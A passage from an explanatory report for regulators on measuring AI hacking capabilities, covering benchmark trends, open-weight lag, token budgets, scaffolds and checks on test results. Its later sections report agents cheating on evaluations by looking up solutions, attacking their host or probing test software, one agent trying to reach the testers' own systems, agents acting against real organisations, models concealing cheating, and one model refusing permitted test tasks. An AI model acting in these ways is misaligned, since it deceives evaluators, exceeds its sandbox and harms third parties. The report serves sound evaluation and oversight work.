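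Most of those benchmarks measure exploitation, which means turning a known flaw into a working attack. Finding flaws is a separate skill, and the evidence on it is weaker. The number of serious flaws recorded by 21 notable organisations was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. The increase could reflect more searching as well as greater ability, because Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in usage credits to help organisations search their software with the new model. Older models might have found many of the same flaws if they had been used for as much searching.

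The widely used and heavily audited software curl was a harder test because its maintainers had already checked it with several AI scanners. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that the new model's advantage in this area was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and better judged which flaws were serious.

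The two findings support different advice. If models have become much better at exploiting known flaws, organisations have less time to install security updates after their release, and a regulator can say so with some confidence. The regulator has much less reason to announce that AI can now find flaws that nothing else could.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

A trend for the best closed models also helps a regulator estimate when similar abilities will be available to everyone. AISI measures the delay by matching each open-weight model to the closed model with the most similar performance and counting the months between their releases. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the delay at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

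The lower figure comes from short hacking tasks, on which the open-weight model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed like Claude Opus 4.6 from February. On the longer network simulations, it only matched Opus 4.5 from the previous November. AISI treats the simulations as weaker evidence because it has few of them. But they are closer to a real attack, so a regulator shouldn't quote the lower figure alone.

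The gap in months between open-weight and closed models can shrink without the models becoming more similar in ability. With an eight-month doubling time, a model eight months behind has half the leader's time horizon. With a doubling time of 4.7 months, a model 5.5 months behind has slightly less than half. On these rough figures, taken from the middle of AISI's ranges, the relative difference in ability hardly changed, but defenders had two or three months less to prepare for each new level of ability.

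Price also matters, because a cheaper model lets an attacker make more attempts for the same money. At advertised prices, one long run on a network simulation cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model. An attacker could buy about 70 DeepSeek runs for the price of one Opus run. However, DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse on The Last Ones than Sonnet 4.5, a closed model seven months older, so the extra runs may not make up for its weaker performance.

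The British and American institutes tested a stronger candidate later in July. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, had released Kimi K3 as a hosted service and announced that the weights would follow. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compared it with other models on The Last Ones and on ExploitBench, a set of 41 real flaws in the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. These are results on The Last Ones, with up to 100 million tokens per attempt:

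| Model | Released | Weights | Average steps, of 32 | Full completions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | Closed | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (first version tested) | April 2026 | Closed | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | Open | 11 | None reported |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Open | 17 | 1 of 10 |

Kimi K3's average progress was comparable with that of Opus 4.6, which was five months older. But it also finished the attack once, which Mythos Preview had been the first model to do, three months earlier. An analyst could defend either five months or three months as the gap. The average better measures typical ability, but the single success matters more for deciding whether to warn the owners of weakly defended networks.

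The difference was wider on ExploitBench. Kimi K3 scored 32%, above GLM-5.2's 24%, but it never reached the most serious outcome, in which an attacker can run any code on the target. The most capable models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. CAISI also places models on a common scale. A model with 400 more points has ten times the odds of solving a task, which would raise a 50% chance to about 91%. Kimi K3's position on that scale has a wide confidence interval because it depends on ExploitBench alone.

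Moonshot later released the weights, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. Adding the gap AISI measured to the date of Mythos Preview would have put an open-weight equivalent between August and November 2026, but AISI had warned that its measurements could not show whether open-weight developers would reproduce that particular jump.

### How a trend line breaks

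Saturation is the most immediate problem. A test can measure a model's horizon only if it includes tasks that the model sometimes fails. If the model passes everything, horizons of 20 and 200 hours fit the results almost equally well, so the results set a lower bound but almost no upper bound. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that METR estimated Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, had forecast in January that the best horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, but by early March thought this was much too low.

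Adding more and longer tasks to a test helps for a while. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), released in January, increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026) already described the enlarged test as "nearly saturated". In May METR added a notice that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. AISI has the same problem with its hacking tasks, the longest of which takes 12 hours. Without the token cap, models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate their time horizons. For such models, analysts should record a minimum time horizon, because a precise figure would mostly reflect the shape of the fitted curve.

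Even when the test is hard enough, the fitted curve can produce odd results. When METR altered Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, although the altered results were strictly better. The model's occasional failures on easy tasks had made the curve shallower, which lengthened the estimated 50% horizon. Other reasonable curves lower the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%. The choice of tasks has a larger effect, often changing the horizon by a factor of two in either direction. Removing the publicly available tasks cut Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%, almost entirely because of a few optimisation problems at which it excelled.

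Human timings are uncertain as well. METR estimates that 80% of individual timings fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of four. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data with this uncertainty included. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

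The doubling time is more stable than the horizon because an error by a constant factor cancels out. If every human timing is twice as long as it should be, every model's horizon doubles and the slope of the line stays the same. An error that changes with task length would not cancel out, for instance if METR gave the hardest tasks to its fastest people. ErnestScribbler could not test for this without more data from METR. A regulatory threshold such as "can complete eight-hour intrusions" depends on the horizon itself, which is less reliable.

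Only a few models define the frontier at any time, so one unusual release can change the estimated trend. AISI checked this by removing each model in turn, and its doubling-time estimate from before Mythos Preview stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. This suggests that no single model distorted the estimate much, but the check cannot account for models that nobody tested. In May 2026, METR had not published a time horizon for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7.

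### Narrow tasks and better measures

Even a well-measured horizon covers only the kinds of task in the test. METR's tasks are mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity problems with clear instructions and automatic scoring. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with figures from work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times longer than Google's. Part of this difference may come from the extrapolation, since Naam did not use horizons that METR had measured directly. The comparison is still a strong reason not to read a benchmark horizon as the length of job an employer could give an AI model.

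METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, supports the same conclusion. Agents completed projects that would take experts days or weeks when progress was easy to check, but did much worse when they needed strategic judgement, stealth or an understanding of an opponent. For hacking, this supports taking the exploitation results seriously, because an exploit plainly works or fails. It leaves more doubt about attacks on well-defended networks, because AISI's simulations have no active defenders and an agent is not penalised for setting off an alarm.

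On 20 November 2026, METR published a newer update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some capabilities were still growing exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A regulator should therefore track trends separately for work that a computer can check and work that needs judgement, even though the second kind is slower and more expensive to score.

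Testers can also compare models by how well they perform for a given amount of money. In a July 2026 note on alternative metrics, METR plotted an agent's score against the amount spent on running it, and did the same for a person. If the agent's curve soon flattens, its score at one reasonable budget is enough. If the curve keeps rising, testers need a measure that includes spending, such as the largest budget at which the agent still does at least as well as a person given the same money. This measure has no finite value once the agent beats the person at every budget, which is when a regulator would most want one.

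A cost ratio can keep rising after an agent has overtaken people. If a security firm charges $20,000 to reach a certain result and an agent reaches it for $400, the agent is 50 times cheaper, and a later model that does it for $100 is 200 times cheaper. A regulator can also use the ratio to see how many more people can now afford the attack, which a horizon leaves out. The ratio cannot describe an attack that only the agent can carry out, because there is no human price to compare with.

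## How new elicitation techniques change measured risk

A test score depends on the model and on how much effort testers put into drawing out its abilities. On AISI's hacking tasks, the best models have an 80% time horizon of roughly two hours if each attempt may use 2.5 million tokens, and the same models reach roughly 14 hours if it may use 50 million. An official who saw only the two-hour figure could wrongly rule out an eight-hour intrusion by an attacker willing to pay for longer runs.

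AISI's mid-2026 article *More compute, more capability*, which gives these figures, recommends that testers report a capability curve, which plots a model's score against the test-time compute they allowed it. If the curve is still rising where the test stops, the score is a lower bound on the model's capability. A flat curve is better evidence that the model has reached its limit, though only for the method the testers used.

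### What testers can change

Improving the prompt is the cheapest elicitation technique. A tester might ask the model to break a problem into parts or check its work, which helps if the model has the relevant knowledge but answers before working through the problem. The extra tokens cost little, and most of the expense is staff time spent adapting prompts, because elicitation methods often transfer poorly between models and tasks, as AISI notes in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* (2025).

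Tools and scaffolds change what a model can attempt by letting it try something and react to the result. On one family of questions in *Proof of Time* (2026), a benchmark about judging scientific ideas, models got almost nothing right without tools and about two-thirds right with them. But building a scaffold takes engineering time. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) reports that METR spent two to three engineer-weeks adjusting scaffolds for just two of the models in its time-horizon study.

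A longer single attempt lets an agent recover from mistakes. The scaffold usually has to summarise earlier steps, because a long run soon exceeds the amount of text a model can take in at once. Longer attempts also use more tokens and time, and agents waste some of both. In *BeyondSWE* (2026), a coding benchmark, results at first improved with more tokens, then flattened or declined, because many of the longest runs consisted of repeated searches and failed repairs.

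Testers can instead use the same number of tokens on many separate attempts and keep the best one. This helps when an agent tends to commit early to a bad plan, because a fresh attempt may start with a different one. The method needs almost no engineering, but testers have to recognise the successful attempt, which is easy when the task is to break into a computer system and hard when it is to give medical advice.

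Further training changes a model's weights, which can add a skill or make the model less likely to refuse requests. It requires suitable data, specialists, and either the weights or a developer's training service, so it matters most for open-weight models. In October 2026 AISI reported that developers' filtering of dangerous material from the training data of open-weight protein models worked, but that further training could undo its effect in some cases. A tester who only prompts such a model would miss the possibility of undoing the filtering.

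AISI cites research in which elicitation techniques improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would have. With a gain of that size, a model trained with 5 × 10^24 operations, half the EU threshold, could perform like one trained with between 2.5 × 10^25 and 10^26.

### AISI's capability curves

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) wrote the technical paper behind much of AISI's work, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks covering software, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge. They added existing AISI data for up to ten models on two hacking benchmarks. Each model attempted every task five times under each set of conditions.

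The team kept the method simple so that others could repeat it. All the models in the main experiment used the same scaffold, which summarised earlier steps when a run grew long and let the agent submit up to 999 answers. In half of the runs, the agent received feedback on whether each answer was correct, and in the other half it received only confirmation that the answer was saved. A run ended early if the agent kept submitting the same answer.

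The researchers did not need a separate run for every budget. They ran each attempt up to a high limit, noted how many tokens the agent had used when it first succeeded, and calculated the score at every smaller budget:

S(t) = (1/N) × Σ sᵢ · 1(κᵢ ≤ t)

Here N is the number of attempts, sᵢ is 1 if attempt i ever succeeded and 0 otherwise, and κᵢ is the number of tokens used by the time of its first success. The last term is 1 if κᵢ is within the budget t and 0 otherwise. If three of four attempts succeed, after 0.8 million, 6 million and 30 million tokens, the score is 25% at a budget of 1 million tokens, 50% at 10 million and 75% at 50 million.

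The effect of larger token budgets varied widely across benchmarks. In the table, a model counts as still improving if its score at the largest budget was rising by at least one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Largest budget, in tokens | Average gain over the typical published budget | Models still improving at the largest budget |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
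| TerminalBench (software, command line) | 86 | 10 million | 1.3 points | All six |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software, repairs to real code) | 100 | 30 million | 0.3 points | Some |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 12 | 10 million | 11.7 points | Mostly the newer ones |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 100 | 5 million | 11.9 points | Some |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 100 | 10 million | 0.3 points | None |
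| AISI's narrow hacking tasks | 71 | 50 million | Not calculated | All ten |
| The Last Ones (network attack) | 1, with 32 steps | 100 million | Not calculated | Three of five |

The gains on software are small because McFadyen and colleagues measured them from the largest token budgets used in published tests, by which point most of the improvement had already happened. Published tests allow the equivalent of about 0.9 million to 7.3 million tokens on TerminalBench, and about 0.5 million to 16 million on SWE-Bench Pro. AISI started from 1 million tokens, and its article reports that raising the budget to 10 million improved performance on the same two benchmarks by about 25%. A regulator therefore has little reason to doubt a software score from a test with a budget near the top of these ranges, but a score from the bottom could be far too low.

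The hacking results are more concerning. About 8% of AISI's narrow tasks required a budget above 10 million tokens to solve, and some needed as many as 50 million. No model finished The Last Ones, the 20-hour network attack, with a budget below 30 million. A laboratory that stopped its agents at 10 million tokens would have reported that no model could complete the attack.

A low token cap affects long tasks most because they need more tokens. For each of 211 software tasks and 78 hacking tasks, AISI compared the fewest tokens used in a successful run with the time a skilled person would need. A one-minute task took an agent thousands of tokens and an hour-long task took millions, and AISI estimates that a week-long task would take billions. Individual tasks vary a lot around this pattern, and AISI has checked it only for software and hacking. Within those fields, an analyst can use it to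 spot a suspicious failure. For example, if an agent fails a ten-hour task with a cap of one million tokens, the failure is very weak evidence about the model's ability.

Newer models also made better use of large budgets. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models improved mainly by solving more tasks and doing so more consistently, while token savings were smaller and less regular. However, AISI reported that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark.

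### Where more tokens do not help

On HealthBench, every model's score levelled off within the usual budget of 16,000 tokens. AISI's explanation is that extra compute helps most when an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code or testing an exploit, and an agent giving medical advice has no comparable test to run.

This plateau depends on how the tokens are used. When McFadyen and colleagues divided the same total budget among ten separate attempts instead of using it on one long attempt, the share of HealthBench cases with at least one above-median answer rose from 50% to 78%. On SWE-Bench Pro, the success rate rose only from 67% to 70%, and on FrontierMath, three of the newest models scored lower. A tester who tries only one way of using a budget can therefore underestimate what a model can do.

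Agents sometimes perform poorly because of their own decisions. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) tested whether agents could turn their abilities into reusable programs that take few resources to run, with a cap of 5 million tokens. Many runs hit the cap, and some agents improved substantially without it. But the cap did not explain the poor results of most agents, and one agent submitted a partial answer with almost 4.95 million tokens left.

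Models can also achieve very different results with the same number of tokens. In *AnalogLayoutWorld* (2026), a test of circuit design, GPT-6 Astra averaged 0.75 using 11.2 million tokens per task, while the open-weight GLM-5.3 scored 0.48 using 34.5 million. A register that compares models should therefore list cost as well as tokens used.

Some evidence suggests that larger budgets help attackers more than defenders. In *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), larger budgets raised scores on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, but did not meaningfully improve them on BOTS v1, a test of defensive security work. This is only one pair of benchmarks, and the difference may arise because the defensive one gives agents fewer ways to check their answers. Regulators still have reason to test both kinds of work before assuming that a new technique helps both sides equally.

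### What a larger budget costs

In March 2026, AISI published an earlier study with Irregular, a company that also tests models' hacking ability. According to the study, *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a larger budget per attempt had rarely changed results until late 2025, because agents lost track of what they were doing or failed to recover from errors. The two organisations tested older models alongside ones released in November 2025. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns (steps by the agent). The newer models could productively use budgets 10 to 50 times larger than was usual in the field.

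AISI's success rates rose by about the same number of percentage points each time the token budget doubled, so later gains took many more tokens than early ones. In AISI's example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million. That is 4.6 doublings, at about 5.4 points each. Another 25 points would take another 4.6 doublings, to 1.25 billion tokens, if the pattern held.

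Each attempt cost little. An attempt with AISI's 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. Irregular's attempts averaged from under $1 for easy challenges to about $20 for most hard ones, with a few close to $100. At the highest rate AISI paid, the attempt with 1.25 billion tokens would cost about $1,500. These costs add up quickly for a testing institute that has to repeat hundreds of tasks several times with each model, but an attacker may need only one task to succeed.

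Irregular suggested measuring cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This cost is high when the budget is very small, because almost no attempts succeed. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again when the extra tokens mostly prolong attempts that have already gone wrong. The budget at which it is lowest is roughly what a sensible attacker would spend.

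The study covered only hacking, and its samples were too small to give precise success rates. AISI also could not say exactly how much of the improvement came from the scaffold rather than the model. The later work on seven benchmarks found similar gains in mathematics and expert knowledge, which partly addresses the study's narrow scope.

### Thirteen months of progress from a larger budget

In the example at the start of this section, raising the token budget twentyfold increased the measured horizon from 2 hours to 14. This is a factor of 7, or about 2.8 doublings (log₂ 7 ≈ 2.8). AISI's estimate of the doubling time in the previous section, measured at 2.5 million tokens, was 4.7 months. At that rate, new models would take about 13 months to produce the same increase.

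Tasks of 14 hours are already possible for anyone who pays for the larger budget, so this comparison describes only the size of the gains and does not forecast what will become possible in 13 months. Regulators also can't expect the same gain every year, because another twentyfold increase would mean a billion tokens per attempt, and the curve might flatten before then. The 14-hour figure is uncertain, since the longest of AISI's narrow hacking tasks takes a person only 12 hours.

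The token budget affects the trend as well as individual scores. For models released over the past year, AISI found that the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. If the doubling time at the smaller budget is 4.7 months, a trend 60% steeper has a doubling time of 4.7 ÷ 1.6, or about 2.9 months. This conversion is rough because the 4.7-month figure was estimated over a longer period.

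The smaller budget is better for estimating what an attacker with little money can do, and the larger one is better for estimating what a well-funded group can do. Mixing the two budgets would be a serious error. If a regulator tested one model at 2.5 million tokens in January and its successor at 50 million in July, the difference in results would reflect both the better model and the bigger budget, and the regulator couldn't separate the two effects without testing again.

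### How much the scaffold matters

Scaffolds are harder to compare than budgets because they have no common scale, so the best evidence comes from experiments that change the scaffold and keep the model and tasks the same. Starace tested three scaffolds with five models on 139 questions from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants that requires web searches, file reading and several steps of reasoning. Starace ran each combination three times on every question. In one scaffold, called ReAct, the model alternates between reasoning and acting. Another divides the work among a planner, an actor and a rater that reviews progress. In the third, the model writes a complete plan before carrying it out.

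On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% with ReAct and 84% with the planner, actor and rater. A reader who didn't know the scaffolds differed would probably think the scores came from different generations of model. The gap for GPT-5.5 was only six points. Among Anthropic's models, the strongest gained the most on these questions, although Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on their scaffolds.

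The 28-point gap for Opus excludes runs spoiled by a software fault, and falls to 14 points if those runs count as failures. ReAct also used a different web browser from the other scaffolds, so some of the gap may come from the tools. Starace switched off the models' extended reasoning to limit costs, and the gaps might differ with it on. However, the finding is close to an earlier one that Starace cites, in which better elicitation raised Claude Sonnet 3.5's score on a software benchmark from 33% to 62.2%.

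The better scaffolds didn't necessarily use more resources. On the harder questions, ReAct averaged 22 tool calls per attempt, compared with about nine for the scaffold with a planner, actor and rater, and about six for the one that planned first. An attacker who downloads a good scaffold may get better results for less money. Testers also can't apply a standard correction for a weak scaffold, because the same change in scaffold helped some models greatly and others hardly at all.

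Scaffolds can affect measured behaviour too. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) ran 60,112 evaluations of six models on tests of bias, truthfulness, excessive refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Two common scaffolds each lowered the average safety score by less than one point. A third, which splits a question among several copies of the model, lowered it by 7.3 points. Much of that drop may have come from a change in question format. The scaffold often removed the multiple-choice options when it split a question, and scores on the same questions differed by roughly 5 to 20 points depending on whether options were included.

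The averages hid large differences between models. On the sycophancy test, the scaffold that splits questions lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. To learn how an agent will behave, a regulator has to test the combination of model and scaffold that people use.

### AISI's protocol for elicitation experiments

Because so many choices affect the result, testers can easily misjudge how well a technique works. In July 2025 AISI published a protocol for elicitation experiments, after its teams had spent two months standardising their methods. The protocol begins with a baseline, which is the model's score without the new technique. Researchers also decide in advance what kind of analysis they will do, and run a small pilot to find faults before running the full experiment.

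The protocol also requires researchers to use different tasks for tuning and for the final score. If they adjust a prompt until it works on 50 tasks and then report the score on the same 50, part of the improvement will be luck. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026) suggests dividing the tasks into three groups: two to five for exploring by hand, 70% to 80% of the total for tuning, and the remaining 20% to 30% for the final measurement.

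This is hard to do with the most realistic agent tests, because they contain so few tasks. The Last Ones is a single attack, so a scaffold tuned on it may be fitted to that one computer network. The best check is to test the scaffold on a second network that its developer has never seen. The network of institutes wrote its guidance mainly for simpler tests, and refers readers elsewhere for the design of agent tests.

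When an agent fails, testers have to decide whether the failure is evidence about the model. METR (2024) distinguished real failures from spurious ones in its guidelines. If a tool crashes because of a bug in the test, for example, testers may repair it and run the task again. They may also try to fix real weaknesses, but only on the practice tasks, because correcting a real mistake during the final test would be helping the agent.

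AISI's researchers report failed techniques as well as successful ones, so that colleagues do not repeat the failures. They also consider who could use a technique, distinguishing between an attacker's technical skill, knowledge of the subject, and access to computing power. A criminal gang might have plenty of money but nobody who could tell whether a model's chemistry was correct.

### When a new technique appears

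A monitoring service needs a routine for recording new techniques, since it will encounter them every week and cannot test them all. An analyst should first record where each technique came from, which models it worked on and how much it reportedly raised their scores. The analyst should also record what the technique requires, including whether it needs access to the model's weights, and whether its code is public. If the technique would help an attacker, the regulator should restrict access to the details.

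Testers then run the promising techniques on a fixed set of models, perhaps the best closed model, the best open-weight model, a cheap one and an older one. The older model shows whether a technique changes conclusions the regulator reached long ago. Testers also need to isolate hacking agents securely during long runs, as AISI learned when its agents acted against real people and organisations during a test.

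Take Birch, the imaginary open-weight model that failed its January test. Besides trying the new scaffold at the old budget and the larger one, the team should repeat both tests with the January scaffold, because otherwise it could not tell which change made the difference. The results might look like this:

| Scaffold | Token budget | Successes | Cost per attempt | Cost per success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
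| January | 2.5 million | 0 of 20 | $0.50 | No successes |
| January | 25 million | 1 of 20 | $4 | $80 |
| New | 2.5 million | 2 of 20 | $0.50 | $5 |
| New | 25 million | 8 of 20 | $4 | $10 |

The scaffold and the larger budget each help a little, but together they raise the success rate to 40%. An attacker who can retry unnoticed would do best with the small budget, at $5 per success. An attacker who expects defenders to react after the first failure would pay for the larger budget. Twenty attempts are too few for precise figures. With two successes in 20, the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 32%. AISI has released a free tool called optstop that helps testers use their compute where the uncertainty is greatest.

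The team should now restate the January result without deleting it. It might record that Birch failed all 20 attempts with the January scaffold and 2.5 million tokens, and succeeded in 8 of 20 with the new scaffold and 25 million. With both findings in the register, an official can see why an earlier decision was reasonable and why it may need to change.

Assessments of other models may depend on the restated result. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes a common industry method in which a developer judges a new model safe enough because it scores below an earlier model the developer has already accepted. If a new technique makes the earlier model dangerous, the developer or regulator has to reassess every model that passed by comparison with it.

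If a new elicitation technique helps newer models more than older ones, as larger token budgets did in AISI's tests, it also changes the trend's doubling time. Analysts should recalculate the trend only from models tested in the same way, and mark the others as not retested. They won't be able to do this for many published scores. McFadyen and colleagues found that 42 of the 61 published sources they examined gave no token budget.

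The last step is to ask whether the attackers the regulator is worried about could use the technique. At $10 per success, any of them could afford to use Birch for this intrusion, so skill would be the main obstacle. That obstacle is small if the scaffold installs with one command, but if an expert has to correct the agent every hour, the technique may matter only for well-organised groups.

When a technique is too expensive for attackers to use today, the analyst should set a date to reassess it. If a successful attack costs $40,000 and the regulator is worried about criminals with $5,000 to spend, the price has to halve three times before they can afford it. At one halving every six months, that would take 18 months. A new open-weight model could bring the price down much sooner, so the analyst should repeat the calculation whenever one is released.

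### Realistic or maximum effort?

Maximum elicitation can overstate everyday risk. Most people use a model through an ordinary app and would never build a scaffold or run an agent for 50 million tokens. Testers can also give an agent help that it wouldn't have in practice. On Humanity's Last Exam, letting an agent answer repeatedly raised its success rate by 25 points when it learned whether each answer was correct, but by only 9 points when it didn't. Someone who needed the answer usually couldn't give the agent that feedback. A regulator that took the higher score to reflect normal use could impose burdensome restrictions because of an ability that few users would ever see.

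This objection is strong for common, moderate harms. To estimate how often a chatbot gives patients bad advice, testers should use the prompts, tools and budgets that patients have. McFadyen and colleagues found that models tested on HealthBench often produced a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. Scoring the best answer would overstate the model's performance, because a patient would not know which answer to choose.

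The objection that elicitation tests overstate real-world risk is much weaker for rare and severe harms. If one group in a million puts serious effort into an attack, the average user's experience does not show what that group can achieve. In hacking, an attacker can see from the target system's response whether an exploit worked, so tests that provide this feedback are realistic. An open-weight model also remains available while scaffolds improve and prices fall, so a regulator has to consider what people will be able to do with it later.

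According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the EU's Code of Practice requires signatories to use at least state-of-the-art elicitation that matches both the capabilities of potential misusers and the model's expected use. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science says that elicitation need not always aim for the highest possible score.

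A regulator should therefore ask for one score under ordinary conditions and another for the most capable attacker it considers plausible, with the budget and scaffold used for each. *CT0* (2026), a paper on a cybersecurity model, accepts the best of several attempts as an upper bound for governing risk, but argues against plotting it on the same chart as a single attempt with a fixed budget. Even the best of several attempts may not be a true upper bound. AISI deliberately used simple methods in its 2026 work, and a determined group with a better scaffold or a specially trained model could exceed every score it reported.

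## Checking a test result before relying on it

A score can be misleading even when the tester fully reports the budget and scaffold, so an analyst should check each result before putting it in a briefing. If a developer reports that its model failed a dangerous task, the analyst should first look for reasons the score might be too low, such as refusals or broken tools. If a company announces that its model outperforms human experts, cheating and leaked test questions are more likely problems.

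### Scores that are too high

Agents sometimes pass a test without doing the task. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, defines cheating as reaching a goal through a shortcut that is outside the task's scope or against its rules. In AISI's hacking tasks, an agent has to attack a simulated computer system to find a "flag", a string of characters hidden in it. Some agents instead searched the internet for the solution, attacked the machine they were running on, or probed the test software in case it leaked the answer.

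AISI used another model to read the record of each run and mark suspected cheating. It found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations, and every model it checked had tried it. The rates ranged from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% (67 of 475 runs) for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder. These are minimum figures, because the monitoring model may have missed some cases. More capable models did not cheat more often in AISI's tests, and studies elsewhere disagree on whether they do, according to *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. An analyst therefore can't correct for cheating by reducing every score by a standard amount.

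Attempted cheating only inflates a score if it works and nobody notices. AISI's staff read transcripts by hand before publishing capability results, and to the best of their knowledge, no successful cheating has affected the published scores. Testers who skip this step could publish scores that are much too high, especially on hard tasks. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that when METR reviewed apparently successful runs on tasks that take people more than eight hours, it judged at least 16% of them illegitimate. At that rate, an agent that seemed to succeed in 50 runs out of 100 would have at most 42 real successes.

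Asking the agent whether it cheated is unreliable. In AISI's experiments, models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time, and they often wrote no reasoning about it that a monitor could have caught. Telling an agent not to cheat may not help much either. In a 2025 METR experiment that Rogero cites, agents cheated in 80% of runs whether or not the instructions included "Please do not cheat".

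Looking only at suspiciously high scores misses many cases of cheating. In METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), staff began with unusually high-scoring runs, then read every run in the three groups of tasks where they had found cheating. This turned up far more cases, because many attempts to cheat had failed and left the score low. On tasks where high scores didn't stand out, METR used a second model as a reviewer. The score check and the reviewer model both raised many false alarms, so an automatic flag is best treated as a reason to read the transcript.

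Whether a cheating run should count as a failure depends on what the regulator wants to know. An agent that finds a published solution online has shown little hacking skill, but one that breaks into the test software may have shown a lot. In one AISI test, a configuration error made the task impossible, and the agent wrote and ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own systems, though it did no damage. An analyst can't use that run to judge the agent's ability at the intended task, but a briefing should still mention it as evidence of what the agent will try.

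A score can also be too high because of contamination, meaning the model saw the test questions or answers during training. Contamination was one of two reasons OpenAI gave in February 2026 for no longer reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of 500 software problems from public projects. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that researchers used GPT-5 to question models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about each problem. All three could reproduce the original human fix, or exact details of the problem, in at least some cases.

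The other reason was that the benchmark rejected correct answers. OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. They found that about 82 of the problems (59.4%) had faults that made them extremely difficult or impossible to solve. Some tests required a particular function name that the problem description never mentioned. If nobody could solve those 82 honestly, the highest honest score would be about 84%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%.

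These two errors don't cancel out, because a model that remembers the original fix may know the function name that the faulty test requires, so it can pass where a better programmer would fail. OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement because OpenAI's checks had found fewer and milder signs of contamination there. But in June 2026 Cursor, a company that makes coding tools, had a model audit 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro. The auditing model classified 63% of the successful runs as having retrieved a known solution, according to Rogero. Testers can block such lookups. For its *SWE-bench Verified* results, Epoch AI gives the agent no network access and deletes the part of each project's history that contains the human fix. Neither measure removes what the model learned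 in training, and Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed". When a high score matters to a decision, the analyst should look for a similar result on private questions.

### Scores that are too low

A model can fail a test without having properly attempted it. In October 2025 AISI published a review of 6,390 transcripts, the full records of agents' instructions, messages, commands and results. Nine models from two developers, released between February 2024 and May 2025, had attempted each of 71 hacking tasks ten times, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. AISI's researchers read a sample of the transcripts, measured features such as length and tool use across the whole set, and then used keyword searches and another model to look for specific faults.

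One model refused to engage in at least 30% of its attempts. It kept entering an apology in the answer-submission tool, which it called 60,000 times in 710 attempts. The scoring system counted these refusals as ordinary failures. If a model solves 35% of all its attempts but refuses another 30%, it has solved half of those it didn't refuse. That figure could still be wrong, because the model may have refused harder tasks more often.

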